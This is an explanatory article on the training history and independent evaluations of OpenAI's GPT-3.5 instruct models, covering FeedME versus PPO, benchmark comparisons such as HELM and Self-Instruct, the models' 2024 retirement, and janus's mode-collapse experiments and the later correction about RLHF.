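In late 2022, OpenAI's model index listed text-davinci-002 as a FeedME model, like text-davinci-001, but one built on code-davinci-002 instead of GPT-3. The index also introduced the name GPT-3.5 for the new family. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) reported OpenAI's definition of GPT-3.5 as a series of models trained on a blend of text and code from before the fourth quarter of 2021, and noted that the company hadn't announced the series before. The article still called text-davinci-002 a GPT-3 model.

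The name code-davinci-002 is misleading too, because it suggests a specialized programming model. The model was also trained on ordinary text, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists it among the base models.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it wrote that it had rebuilt its entire training system over the previous two years and had trained GPT-3.5 "a year ago" as a first test run. (The date must be approximate, since customers were already using text-davinci-002 by then.) This suggests that GPT-3.5 was a new training run rather than an extension of davinci. The two base models therefore differed in their data, the length of text they could handle and their training system, and they may also have differed in size.

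### Why 001 and 002 don't isolate the instruction training

Both models used FeedME, but not necessarily on the same examples. OpenAI's documentation warned that models with the same training method might have different data, because it generally used the best data available at the time. Separating the effect of the new base from that of any new tuning data would take four models, and OpenAI released two of them:

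| Base model | FeedME as used for text-davinci-001 | FeedME as used for text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | **Missing** |
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | **Missing** | text-davinci-002 |

Let $s(b,t)$ be the score on some test of a model with base $b$ and tuning $t$. The improvement from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 is then

$$s(3.5, 2) - s(3, 1) = \big[s(3.5, 1) - s(3, 1)\big] + \big[s(3.5, 2) - s(3.5, 1)\big].$$

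The first bracket is the gain from the new base and the second is the gain from the new tuning. Both contain $s(3.5, 1)$, the score of a model that OpenAI never offered. Suppose text-davinci-001 scores 40 and text-davinci-002 scores 70. The new base accounts for nearly all of the improvement if that model would have scored 68, but the new tuning accounts for nearly all of it if the model would have scored 42.

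Testing the untuned base models helps a little to separate the effect of tuning from that of the base model. If tuning raises davinci from 30 to 40 and code-davinci-002 from 55 to 70, it adds 10 points to the old base and 15 to the new one. But the larger gain could be due to better tuning data, or to a base model that gains more from the same data. The result also depends on how well the researcher prompts the base models.

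### Tracing abilities to their sources

On 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) published an essay on where the abilities of OpenAI's models came from, based on work they had done at the Allen Institute for AI. It was later reposted as *How Does ChatGPT Obtain its Ability?* (2023). They used OpenAI's model index, published papers and their own experience with the models to try to attribute each ability to pretraining (the original next-token training), training on code, or instruction tuning.

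Some of the steps rest on OpenAI's documentation, while others are inferences of varying strength:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 is code-davinci-002 with supervised tuning | Documented by OpenAI |
| text-davinci-003 used reinforcement learning | Documented by OpenAI |
| World knowledge and learning from examples in a prompt come from pretraining | Inferred, but davinci had both without any other training |
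| Following new kinds of instructions comes from tuning on many kinds | Inferred; the essay calls it a conclusion supported by at least four papers |
| Tuning brings out abilities the base already has | Inferred; a "strong hypothesis" |
| Multi-step reasoning comes from training on code | Inferred; a hypothesis the authors "tend to believe" |
| GPT-3.5's base is larger than GPT-3 | Inferred; an "educated guess" |

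The claim about code attracted the most interest and has some of the weakest support. It concerns chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Fu and colleagues observed that the original GPT-3 couldn't do this, and that text-davinci-001, which they presumed had not been tuned on code, did it much worse than the 002 models. Google's PaLM, with about 5% code in its training data, could do it. Fu and colleagues first wrote that text-davinci-001 couldn't reason this way at all, but corrected the essay after Denny Zhou, a researcher at Google, objected.

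Like 001 and 002, the models in these comparisons differed in much more than their training on code. PaLM was also far larger than GPT-3. The essay's better evidence is code-cushman-001, a Codex model that could also reason in steps with only about 12 billion parameters, so size is unlikely to explain its ability. Fu and colleagues acknowledged that they had only correlations. They proposed comparing code-cushman-001 with T5 and Flan-T5, two Google models of similar size, but T5 has a different network design, so even that test wouldn't have isolated the effect of training on code.

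Like OpenAI, Fu and colleagues argued that tuning brings out abilities the model already has. Their evidence was the small amount of tuning data, which they put at 77,000 examples. That figure matches the combined number of training prompts for the three stages in the InstructGPT paper, so it describes the research models, and OpenAI hasn't published the equivalent for text-davinci-002. The argument would hold even if the data set were several times larger, since pretraining used hundreds of billions of tokens, but a small data set could still teach a narrow skill.

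Fu and colleagues had stronger evidence for their inference that code-davinci-002 was not built from davinci. The newer model had more recent training data and accepted requests of about 8,000 tokens, roughly four times davinci's limit. GPT-3 learns a separate representation for each position in its input, so extending a trained model that far is difficult and can badly damage its performance. OpenAI later described GPT-3.5 as a test run of a new system, which also supports the inference.

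The essay also contains mistakes. It dates text-davinci-002 to May or June 2022, at least six weeks too late, and calls its tuning samples "self-generated", whereas Leike said FeedME samples came from a mix of earlier models. More seriously, it describes code-davinci-002 as a base model in one place and as instruction-tuned in another. If code-davinci-002 were instruction-tuned, comparing it with text-davinci-002 would show only the effect of additional tuning.

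OpenAI's classification of code-davinci-002 as a base model supports the first description. The two models share a base, which makes the comparison between them one of the most useful in the essay. Fu and colleagues concluded that tuning had made the model better at tasks without worked examples but worse at learning from examples in the prompt. They thought this trade-off was probably a side effect of supervised instruction tuning rather than something OpenAI intended.

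### text-davinci-003: PPO on the newer base

text-davinci-003 followed on 28 November 2022. It belonged to the GPT-3.5 family like its predecessor, but OpenAI had trained it with PPO against a reward model. Scale AI called it a "true" RLHF model, in contrast to text-davinci-002. Microsoft lists the same maximum request and the same training-data cutoff for both, which is consistent with a shared base.

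The comparison between 002 and 003 is therefore better controlled than the one between 001 and 002. Scale AI ran small tests soon after text-davinci-003's release. On 250 Yelp reviews, with four labeled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 identified the sentiment correctly 91.6% of the time and text-davinci-003 87.2%. The difference of 11 reviews could be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's, and about the same as text-davinci-002's with examples.

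This pattern suggests that text-davinci-002 could already classify the reviews but did so less reliably when given only an instruction. Leike made a similar point about the new model in a post quoted by The Decoder, writing that it scored higher on human preference ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than its base.

The style of the answers changed more visibly. When Scale AI asked for one-sentence summaries, text-davinci-002 averaged 23 words and text-davinci-003 averaged 42. The newer model was also much better at writing rhyming poems. The Decoder showed both models' answers to a question about which frameworks a developer could use for a web application and the pros and cons of each. text-davinci-002 named three and wrote that each had its own pros and cons, without listing any. text-davinci-003 gave a numbered list with specific pros and cons for each framework.

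Scale AI had supplied human feedback for text-davinci-003 and used its own workforce to judge some of the outputs, so its tests were not independent. The difference in word counts is large, though, and doesn't depend on anyone's judgment.

It is harder to say how much of the change was due to PPO. OpenAI had eight more months to collect feedback, and it didn't disclose whether both models learned from the same data. It's also unclear whether PPO training started from code-davinci-002 fine-tuned on demonstrations or from text-davinci-002. If it started from text-davinci-002, the comparison would show the effect of adding PPO to FeedME rather than replacing FeedME with PPO. The InstructGPT paper compares PPO with supervised training on a common base, but its supervised models learned only from demonstrations, so it doesn't settle the question either.

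### Retirement in January 2024

In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the entire instruct series on 4 January 2024, along with the original base models. It wanted to free up computing capacity and concentrate on its newer chat interface, which already accounted for 97% of its API's GPT usage. OpenAI recommended replacing every instruct model with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which it described as trained similarly to text-davinci-003. It therefore directed customers still using a FeedME model to one closer to the PPO model.

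One developer complained in the forum thread *Old models are already gone* that the models had disappeared before the announced shutdown date, when the developer still needed GPT-3 to test documentation. Microsoft, however, planned to let customers with existing deployments keep using several of the models, including text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, until 14 June 2024.

One of the replacement models, *davinci-002*, also has a confusing name. It is a base model with no instruction training, intended to replace the original curie and davinci, and is neither text-davinci-002 nor the base that text-davinci-002 was built on. OpenAI planned to redirect requests for "davinci" to it automatically, so a researcher who reran an old script after the shutdown could have collected results from a different model without noticing. Requests for text-davinci-002 were not redirected, so developers had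 to change the name themselves.

OpenAI now defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API. It says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards, but doesn't mention these models. Nobody outside OpenAI could have kept a copy, because it never released the weights.

Researchers can still reanalyze saved outputs, but they can't check whether a result from 2022 depended on the wording of a prompt, or draw enough new samples to measure how varied a model's answers were. They also can't compare text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002 on newer reasoning tests, because OpenAI shut down both models. Only OpenAI could train the two missing models in the table, and only if it has kept the original base models and tuning data.

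## Independent tests of the deployed models

Researchers outside OpenAI ran most of their tests of the deployed models in 2022 and early 2023. Their results matter because Ouyang and colleagues' human evaluations used research models that customers couldn't access.

The most useful tests compare an instruct model with its own base model, such as text-davinci-001 with davinci, or text-davinci-002 with code-davinci-002. Comparing text-davinci-002 with davinci mixes the effect of instruction training with the effect of a newer base model, and two of the best-known studies relied partly on that comparison.

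### News summaries

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, compared OpenAI's base and instruct models at three sizes. They took 100 articles from each of two standard collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM, which contains BBC articles. They asked each model to summarize the CNN/DailyMail articles in three sentences and the XSUM articles in one. Three paid annotators rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence and relevance, and judged whether it was faithful to the article.

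They listed the instruct models as ada v1, curie v1 and davinci v2. These were almost certainly text-ada-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-002. The averages for CNN/DailyMail were:

| Model | Faithful, no examples | Coherence, no examples | Relevance, no examples | Faithful, five examples | Coherence, five examples | Relevance, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.29 | 1.92 | 1.84 | 0.86 | 3.73 | 3.85 |
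| ada instruct v1 | 0.88 | 4.02 | 4.26 | 0.84 | 3.84 | 4.07 |
| curie | 0.29 | 1.77 | 1.93 | 0.97 | 3.87 | 4.17 |
| curie instruct v1 | 0.97 | 4.24 | 4.59 | 0.96 | 4.30 | 4.43 |
| davinci | 0.76 | 2.65 | 3.50 | 0.99 | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| davinci instruct v2 | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 4.13 | 4.49 |

Without examples in the prompt, the smallest instruct model beat base davinci on all three measures, despite having an estimated 350 million parameters to davinci's 175 billion. It also beat davinci on all three on XSUM, though its lead in faithfulness was only 0.81 to 0.80. Zhang and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning, not size, was the key to summarizing without examples.

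The published results include significance tests against the best score in each column, but no error bars. With 100 articles, the standard error of a faithfulness score can't be more than 0.05, so the gains for ada and curie on CNN/DailyMail are far too large to be chance. The small instruct model's lead over davinci, 0.88 to 0.76, is a little over two standard errors.

In the davinci pair, the base model changed along with the tuning, so the gain can't be attributed to tuning alone. The curie and ada pairs don't have this problem, and they show larger gains. The curie pair is the safest evidence, because OpenAI's model index didn't cover text-ada-001. The conclusion that tuning helped therefore doesn't depend on text-davinci-002.

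Much of the instruct model's gain came from attempting the task properly. In one example, base davinci summarized an article about a £140,000 handbag, wrongly called the bag the most expensive in the world, and then added "What is the main idea of the article?" The instruct model wrote only a short summary.

The right half of the table supports this reading. With five solved examples in the prompt, base davinci's coherence rose from 2.65 to 3.95, close to the instruct model's 4.13. The instruct models kept a small lead in coherence and relevance at every size, but a customer willing to include examples could get most of the instruct models' benefit from a base model.

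Examples in the prompt could also make summaries worse. Annotators judged only 37% of the reference summaries in XSUM faithful. The largest instruct model's faithfulness score fell from 0.97 to 0.77 when its prompt included five of them, probably because it learned from them to add unsupported details.

Zhang and colleagues therefore paid six freelance writers to produce better summaries of 100 articles, and compared these with the largest instruct model's. They wanted summaries of about 50 words from both. The model consistently overshot word limits, so they asked it for 25 words and got an average of 52. (It was apparently better at summarizing than at following an instruction about length.)

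Overall, annotators preferred the model's summaries about as often as the writers'. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some consistently preferred the model's style, while others preferred the writers'. The model copied longer stretches of the article, averaging 12.1 words compared with 2.1 for the writers.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about how the models were trained. They inferred the details from the models' names and cited the InstructGPT paper for the method. As one possible explanation for the largest model's success, they suggested that it had learned from people's preferences between outputs instead of by supervised fine-tuning. That was wrong for text-davinci-002, which was trained with FeedME, a supervised fine-tuning method.

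The result may also be specific to models of that period. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) compared 19 small models and found that most performed about the same before and after instruction tuning, and that the untuned versions were often more faithful to the facts. Llama 3.2 was an exception, since its untuned versions included too much detail. The researchers left the explanation to a later study, but newer base models may have learned more about summarizing in pretraining. The best small models, including one with 3 billion parameters, matched models with 70 billion.

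### New instructions

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) tested how well models handled a wide range of requests, including some unusual ones. The researchers mainly wanted to see how close they could get to text-davinci-001 without OpenAI's customer prompts and paid labelers.

The researchers started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They prompted base davinci with eight task descriptions at a time to generate more, then used it to write inputs and answers for them. After filtering out near-duplicates and obvious failures, they fine-tuned davinci itself on the remaining 52,445 instructions. Generating the data cost about $600 and the fine-tuning cost $338. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, only 54% had a valid instruction, input and answer.

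For the human evaluation, they wrote 252 new instructions on subjects such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. One asked for a road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles, and another for a sentence of first-order logic in plain English. Two of the researchers rated each answer without knowing which model had written it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Valid and satisfying |
| B | Acceptable, with minor errors |
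| C | Relevant, but with significant errors |
| D | Irrelevant or invalid |

The raters agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.58 on the four grades and 0.75 on whether an answer was acceptable (an A or a B). A kappa of 0 indicates chance agreement and 1 indicates perfect agreement.

Base davinci mostly failed to respond to the instructions. text-davinci-001 did much better, but its share of acceptable answers was only 5 percentage points higher than that of the model trained on davinci's own output. This gap is about 13 answers out of 252, and Wang and colleagues gave no error bars. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 4.5 points, so the gap may be due to chance. text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 also did well, and Wang and colleagues called the two models' ability to follow instructions "impressive".

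The researchers wrote the test and the seed tasks and also judged the answers, which may have favored their own model. Their seed tasks were more similar to the 252 test instructions than to the academic test described below. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-001 on real customer requests, so its training data probably included similar instructions too.

The academic test was Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language-processing tasks with written definitions. Wang and colleagues used 119 tasks with 100 questions each and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. If the model's answer has $c$ words, the reference has $r$ words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has $\ell$ words, the usual form of the score is

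$$F = \frac{2\ell}{c + r}.$$

Base davinci scored 6.8 out of 100 and text-davinci-001 scored 40.8. This comparison isolates the effect of tuning on the GPT-3 base, but the size of the gap is misleading because the researchers let each model write up to 1,024 tokens and set no text at which it should stop. Suppose the right answer is "Yes" and a model writes "Yes" followed by 98 irrelevant words. Then $\ell = 1$, $c = 99$ and $r = 1$, so the score is 2%. Wang and colleagues found that davinci tended to repeat itself and keep writing after it should have stopped. A developer could have fixed part of this problem by cutting off the output at the first line break.

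The model trained on davinci's own output scored 39.9, almost level with text-davinci-001. A version of davinci that the researchers trained on Super-NaturalInstructions' separate training tasks scored 49.5, but it did much worse than the self-trained model on the 252 new instructions. This independently supports OpenAI's finding that academic collections were a poor substitute for the requests people make, this time in a comparison that included a deployed model.

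The experiment also bears on OpenAI's view that tuning mostly brings out what a base model can already do. Davinci wrote all of its new training data except the seed tasks. Human ratings almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions. The quality of the answers still mattered, since the result was 10% better when the researchers trained davinci on answers that text-davinci-003 had rewritten.

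Wang and colleagues described the training of text-davinci-001 as supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations, which is nearly correct but omits the top-rated model samples. They warned that the later models were hard to compare with their own because they used newer data and algorithms. They left text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 out of the academic test because it was probably in those models' training data.

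### HELM

text-davinci-002 had its most prominent success in HELM, a large set of tests from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, ran 30 models from 12 organizations on the same 16 core tests, using the same prompts. Most prompts included five worked examples. The researchers repeated each test with three different sets of examples, and used at most 1,000 questions per test.

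"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" ranked the models by how often each was more accurate than another model on the same test. text-davinci-002 came first, winning more than 90% of these comparisons. TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, came second, and an Anthropic model with 52 billion came third.

text-davinci-002 was also the most accurate on all nine question-answering tests, by very different margins. On HellaSwag it scored 81.5% and the runner-up 81.1%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 1.2 points, so the order of the top two means little. On TruthfulQA it scored 62.0%, while the next model scored about 36%.

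The choice of examples could affect scores more than the choice of model. On one test of answering questions from a supplied passage, davinci scored 0.38, 0.61 and 0.64 with the three sets of examples. For 24 of the 28 models in this analysis, however, the typical gap between the best and worst run was under 3 points.

text-davinci-002 had weak spots as well. In a test of sorting studies for a systematic review, it was right 40.8% of the time, while several other models reached 97.5%. On BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias, it was by far the most accurate, at 89.5% against 48.4% for the next model. But when the passage didn't contain enough information to answer, its errors tended to follow common stereotypes. Most of the less accurate models had biases in the opposite direction.

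Liang and colleagues took the high rankings of text-davinci-002 and the Anthropic model as evidence that instruction tuning has broad advantages. This inference is weak for text-davinci-002 because HELM included davinci and the smaller 001 models but not text-davinci-001, so davinci's closest tuned counterpart was built on a different base model. The worked examples also made the tests depend less on following instructions, which tuning should improve most.

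HELM did include text-davinci-002's own base, code-davinci-002, in its reasoning tests, where the base came out ahead:

| Test | davinci-family base, code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 52.1% | 35.0% | Under 16% |
| Artificial reasoning problems in ordinary language | 72.7% | 65.1% | 29.4%, among text models |

text-davinci-002 was far ahead of the other text models, but the newer base is enough to explain its lead. If anything, tuning lowered its scores. There is no such comparison for TruthfulQA, so tuning may have been responsible for the large lead there.

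Leading models have since scored close to 100% on GSM8K, and a current model that scored 35% would be far behind much smaller models.

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that very little was known about how OpenAI had built text-davinci-002, and listed its size as unknown. They described instruction tuning and human feedback accurately, but only in general terms. CRFM's *Models*, part of HELM's later documentation, is more specific. It describes both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 as products of supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations, again without mentioning the top-rated samples. It correctly gives code-davinci-002 as the source of text-davinci-002, but mislabels text-davinci-001 as a GPT-3.5 model.

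### Tests on the same base

Tuning also made code-davinci-002 worse at some tasks other than reasoning. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested davinci, text-davinci-001, code-davinci-002, text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo on nine kinds of language task, using 21 data sets with three prompts for each. Because these models include both base models and their FeedME versions, the effect of tuning can be examined separately for each base.

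The results were mixed, as a few examples show. In the laptop test, the model judges whether a review is positive or negative about a particular feature. In SQuAD, it answers questions about a passage, and in the other two tests it finds the names of people, places and so on in a text. The last three tests use F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missing and extra answers.

| Test | Examples in prompt | text-davinci-001 | code-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 |
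|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop reviews, accuracy | 0 | 85.2 ± 1.7 | 92.9 ± 2.1 | 86.4 ± 0.1 |
| Laptop reviews, accuracy | 3 | 83.3 ± 0.7 | 97.0 ± 1.0 | 85.4 ± 0.4 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 0 | 73.4 ± 11.7 | 83.6 ± 2.7 | 78.6 ± 11.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 3 | 85.4 ± 0.9 | 86.6 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 7.9 |
| Names, CoNLL 2003, F1 | 0 | 18.9 ± 1.1 | 69.0 ± 3.3 | 54.7 ± 1.3 |
| Names, CoNLL 2003, F1 | 3 | 35.7 ± 5.6 | 54.5 ± 2.1 | 61.6 ± 0.9 |
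| Names, ACE 2005, F1 | 0 | 12.7 ± 5.8 | 25.1 ± 2.1 | 35.5 ± 1.6 |
| Names, ACE 2005, F1 | 3 | 26.6 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 1.5 | 35.7 ± 4.0 |

Ye and colleagues reported several scores for each test, on slightly different subsets of the questions, and the scores given here are the first for each test. The ± figures presumably show the spread across the three prompts. They don't include the error from using a small sample, which is a particular concern for code-davinci-002. The researchers tested both base models on only 100 questions per data set, the two FeedME models on up to 1,000, and the newer models on all the questions.

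On CoNLL, with no examples in the prompt, text-davinci-001 scored 18.9 and text-davinci-002 scored 54.7. The new base model, rather than better tuning, could account for the whole improvement, because that base, code-davinci-002, scored 69.0 without instruction tuning.

text-davinci-002 did worse than its base in six of the eight rows, though the differences on SQuAD are well within the spread across prompts. The clearest loss is on laptop reviews with three examples, where the gap of nearly 12 points is too large to blame on the sample. Ye and colleagues found that tuning helped on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and on working out what a pronoun refers to. On most other tasks it made little difference or lowered the score, especially with examples in the prompt. They called this an "alignment tax", the term OpenAI had used for its research models.

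Part of that tax may come from the scoring, because a full-sentence answer gets a lower F1 on SQuAD than the required phrase alone, even if both are right. Ye and colleagues made this point about gpt-3.5-turbo. It probably applies to text-davinci-003 too, since its score rose from 66.8 without examples to 89.6 with three. text-davinci-002 had a different problem, because its results depended heavily on the prompt. With one example it scored 58.8 ± 19.6, well below its score with none.

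Tuning fixed a more basic problem in the older base model, davinci. With no examples in the prompt, davinci could often answer a question if the prompt ended with "Answer", but when the researchers removed that word, it seldom gave an answer they could score. They concluded that it didn't understand instructions.

Neither kind of training made the models much more robust to changes in the input. When laptop reviews were edited to reverse the opinion of the feature in question, text-davinci-002's score fell from 86.4% to 56.7% and text-davinci-001's from 85.3% to 53.6%. The score of the untuned code-davinci-002 fell by a similar amount, from 93.2% to 58.6%.

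Ye and colleagues described the training better than the other studies in this section. They quoted OpenAI's full definition of FeedME, applied it to both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and identified text-davinci-003 as the PPO model. They found that text-davinci-003 was no better than text-davinci-002 on most tasks, and suggested that reinforcement learning had made its answers more humanlike without adding much knowledge.

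### Following a correction

Removing specified offensive words from a sentence sounds like a task on which an instruct model should have the advantage, but in the test by Scheurer and colleagues it had none at the two larger sizes. An earlier version of the study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, reported slightly different scores, with standard errors:

| Size | Base model | Instruct model |
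|---|---|---|
| ada | 1.0% ± 0.3 | 1.6% ± 0.3 |
| babbage | 1.1% ± 0.3 | 2.5% ± 0.4 |
| curie | 8.7% ± 0.8 | 5.4% ± 0.6 |
| davinci | 38.5% ± 1.3 | 35.6% ± 1.3 |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between the davinci models is $\sqrt{1.3^2 + 1.3^2} \approx 1.8$ points. The difference of 2.9 points is only about 1.6 times that, so it is weak evidence that tuning did harm, though better evidence against a large benefit. The loss for curie is clearer, since 3.3 points is more than three standard errors.

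The same researchers got the opposite result when they asked for summaries of Reddit posts. Human evaluators compared the models' summaries of 100 posts with the posters' own, and preferred base davinci's 19.0% ± 3.9 of the time and the instruct model's 35.0% ± 4.8. Tuning therefore improved davinci on an open-ended writing task but not on one with a single correct answer, which fits the contrast between the news summaries and Ye and colleagues' tests.

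Both comparisons appear to keep the base model the same. In the 2022 version, the researchers called the tuned models only "InstructGPT" and cited the InstructGPT paper, which left readers to assume that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning. In the 2023 version, they named text-davinci-001 and described the instruct models as FeedME. The near-identical score for the largest instruct model, 35.8%, suggests that they used the same model both times.

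## How text-davinci-002 was mistaken for a reinforcement-learning model

Some researchers assumed that OpenAI had trained its deployed models with RLHF and used this to explain the models' behavior. The best-documented case began in early November 2022, when janus, the pseudonym of a researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 often gave nearly the same answer each time it received a given prompt, while the original davinci gave many different ones. The post is now called *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), without "due to RLHF", because OpenAI had in fact used supervised fine-tuning.

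Mode collapse is a large loss of variety in a model's outputs, where the model assigns very high probability to a few answers. janus took the term from work on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator in which mode collapse is common.

### Random numbers and dice

In janus's best-known experiment, the prompt asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and began the answer with "Ok, the integer is", so the next token would be the number. A uniformly random choice would give each of the 101 numbers a probability of just under 1%. davinci came fairly close to this, with a slight bias toward 42. text-davinci-002 had a much stronger bias toward 97.

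janus then tried other wordings. The most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and text-davinci-002 gave it anywhere from about 10% to about 70%. Slight edits to a prompt usually left the top number unchanged, but an entirely different prompt often produced a new one. Apart from 42, the numbers that text-davinci-002 favored seemed unrelated to those that davinci favored.

There is a big difference between 10% and 70%. If a model gives answer $i$ the probability $p_i$, the chance that two independent answers match is

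$$C = \sum_i p_i^2.$$

If all 101 numbers are equally likely, the probability that two answers match is $1/101$, or about 1%. If one number is chosen 10% of the time and the others share the rest equally, the probability of a match is 1.8%. If one number is chosen 70% of the time, the probability is at least 49%, or about half. text-davinci-002 was therefore severely collapsed on some prompts and only mildly biased on others.

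People asked for a random number have favorites too, so a model that predicts human answers shouldn't give every number the same probability. To rule out human preferences as the explanation, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker rolled a fair die and reported the result. text-davinci-002 still favored one number, the highest on the die. A reader who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that the model gave 6 a probability of more than 73%, compared with the correct 17%.

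The model did much better when the prompt imitated a Python session and asked for the output of a random-number function. text-davinci-002 then spread its probability more evenly than davinci, though less evenly than code-davinci-002, so it hadn't lost the ability to represent a random choice. The improvement mostly disappeared when janus put the same code inside a chat. Questions and instructions, which probably resembled the model's tuning data, were especially likely to cause collapse.

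### "Are bugs real?"

janus also asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" The answers in the post all took the line that there was no one answer to the question, in very similar words, and the model often gave the next token a probability above 99%. davinci's responses varied much more.

The example was somewhat less extreme than it looked. A reader checked the model's probabilities and found a 38% chance that the answer began with "Yes", a 12% chance that it began with "Bugs are real", and about a 36% chance of the evasive answer. When the reader added a request to answer clearly and concisely, the model gave a straightforward answer more than 95% of the time.

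Some people suggested to janus that text-davinci-002 was merely behaving like a base model at a lower temperature. Temperature is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. At temperature $T$, the software replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher temperatures make them more even. If tuning had only lowered the effective temperature, raising the setting should have restored the variety. janus found that raising it to 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the model soon produced gibberish, but until then its answer stayed close to the usual template.

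For example, suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.9, the top token falls to 53%, the sensible alternatives rise to 14%, and the nonsensical tokens rise to 33%. That much nonsense would ruin any answer longer than a few words.

janus also edited answers partway through and let the model continue. In one test, janus inserted a sentence about people who believe bugs are real because they "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model's final sentence was still word for word the same as before, leaving it up to the individual to decide. janus called such endings "attractors", and found nothing similar in the base model. Another edit did get the model to conclude that bugs are probably real, but it remained just as confident in each token.

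janus had the model continue a story, in the style of an anonymous 4chan post, about a lawyer hired to represent LaMDA, a Google chatbot. In nearly every version, the narrator soon left and the story ended, which surprised janus more than any other result.

### Why janus blamed RLHF

janus's first explanation was that the model had overfitted to its tuning data. That data might have contained many tactful answers to controversial questions, and "Are bugs real?" might have looked like one. The lawyer stories made this seem insufficient, since OpenAI was unlikely to have trained the model on anything similar.

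RLHF seemed a better explanation, partly because ordinary next-token training penalizes unjustified confidence. If a passage continues one way half the time and another way the other half, a model that gives each continuation a 50% probability has an average loss of 0.69, while one that gives them 99% and 1% has an average loss of 2.31. Reinforcement learning rewards high-scoring answers and has no comparable penalty for always producing the same one.

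This argument makes mode collapse unlikely in base davinci, but it doesn't rule out supervised fine-tuning as a cause, because fine-tuning uses the same loss on different text. If the fine-tuning data contains only one kind of answer to a question, a model that matches the data accurately will look overconfident to anyone expecting answers as varied as those on the web.

Two precedents also showed that optimizing against a reward model could cause collapse, but not that it had done so in text-davinci-002. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, a model trained too hard against a reward model wrote almost every summary from one template, with the same misspellings. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about another model that OpenAI had accidentally trained too hard to produce positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt.

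### The correction

On 19 November 2022, janus published *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which reported that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. janus apologized for helping to spread the mistake, changed the original post's title, and added a note asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the post named RLHF as the training method. The rest of the post stayed the same, including its observations of the model's behavior, which didn't depend on the RLHF explanation.

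janus couldn't remember how the assumption had become a certainty. For months, janus had talked to dozens of people about odd behavior "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting, and may have taken the silence of people who seemed likely to know as confirmation. The original post thanked people at OpenAI, among others, for useful discussions.

RLHF seemed likely to make a model repetitive, so the repetition in the experiments made janus more confident that OpenAI had used RLHF. janus then presented the same repetition as an effect of RLHF. This reasoning was circular, and only information about the training could have exposed the mistake.

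Many others had assumed the same thing, and OpenAI's wording made the mistake easy. Its January 2022 announcement presented RLHF as the technique it used to align its models. A footnote mentioned a different method for the API models, but janus found it only on the day of the correction. The name "InstructGPT" also misled people, because OpenAI used it for the RLHF models and, in its documentation, for text-davinci-002.

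### When the model index appeared

The model index eventually listed FeedME as the training method for text-davinci-002 and PPO for text-davinci-003. It also described FeedME as "distilling the best completions from all of our models", a broader definition than the one most researchers quoted.

OpenAI probably published the index in late November 2022, the date given in a comment under janus's original post. A participant in a 2025 argument about the episode dated it to October 2022, but the other evidence fits late November much better. On 19 November, the footnote was the only thing janus knew OpenAI had published about the method. Comments under the correction then said that OpenAI had "just released" a description of its models, which covered text-davinci-003, a model that came out on 28 November. Scale AI referred readers to the index when it compared text-davinci-003 with its predecessor,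 and Fu and colleagues had used the index by 11 December.

OpenAI therefore probably published the index on or around 28 November. An earlier version without text-davinci-003 could have existed only if janus and the people discussing the correction all missed it.

### The test on text-davinci-003

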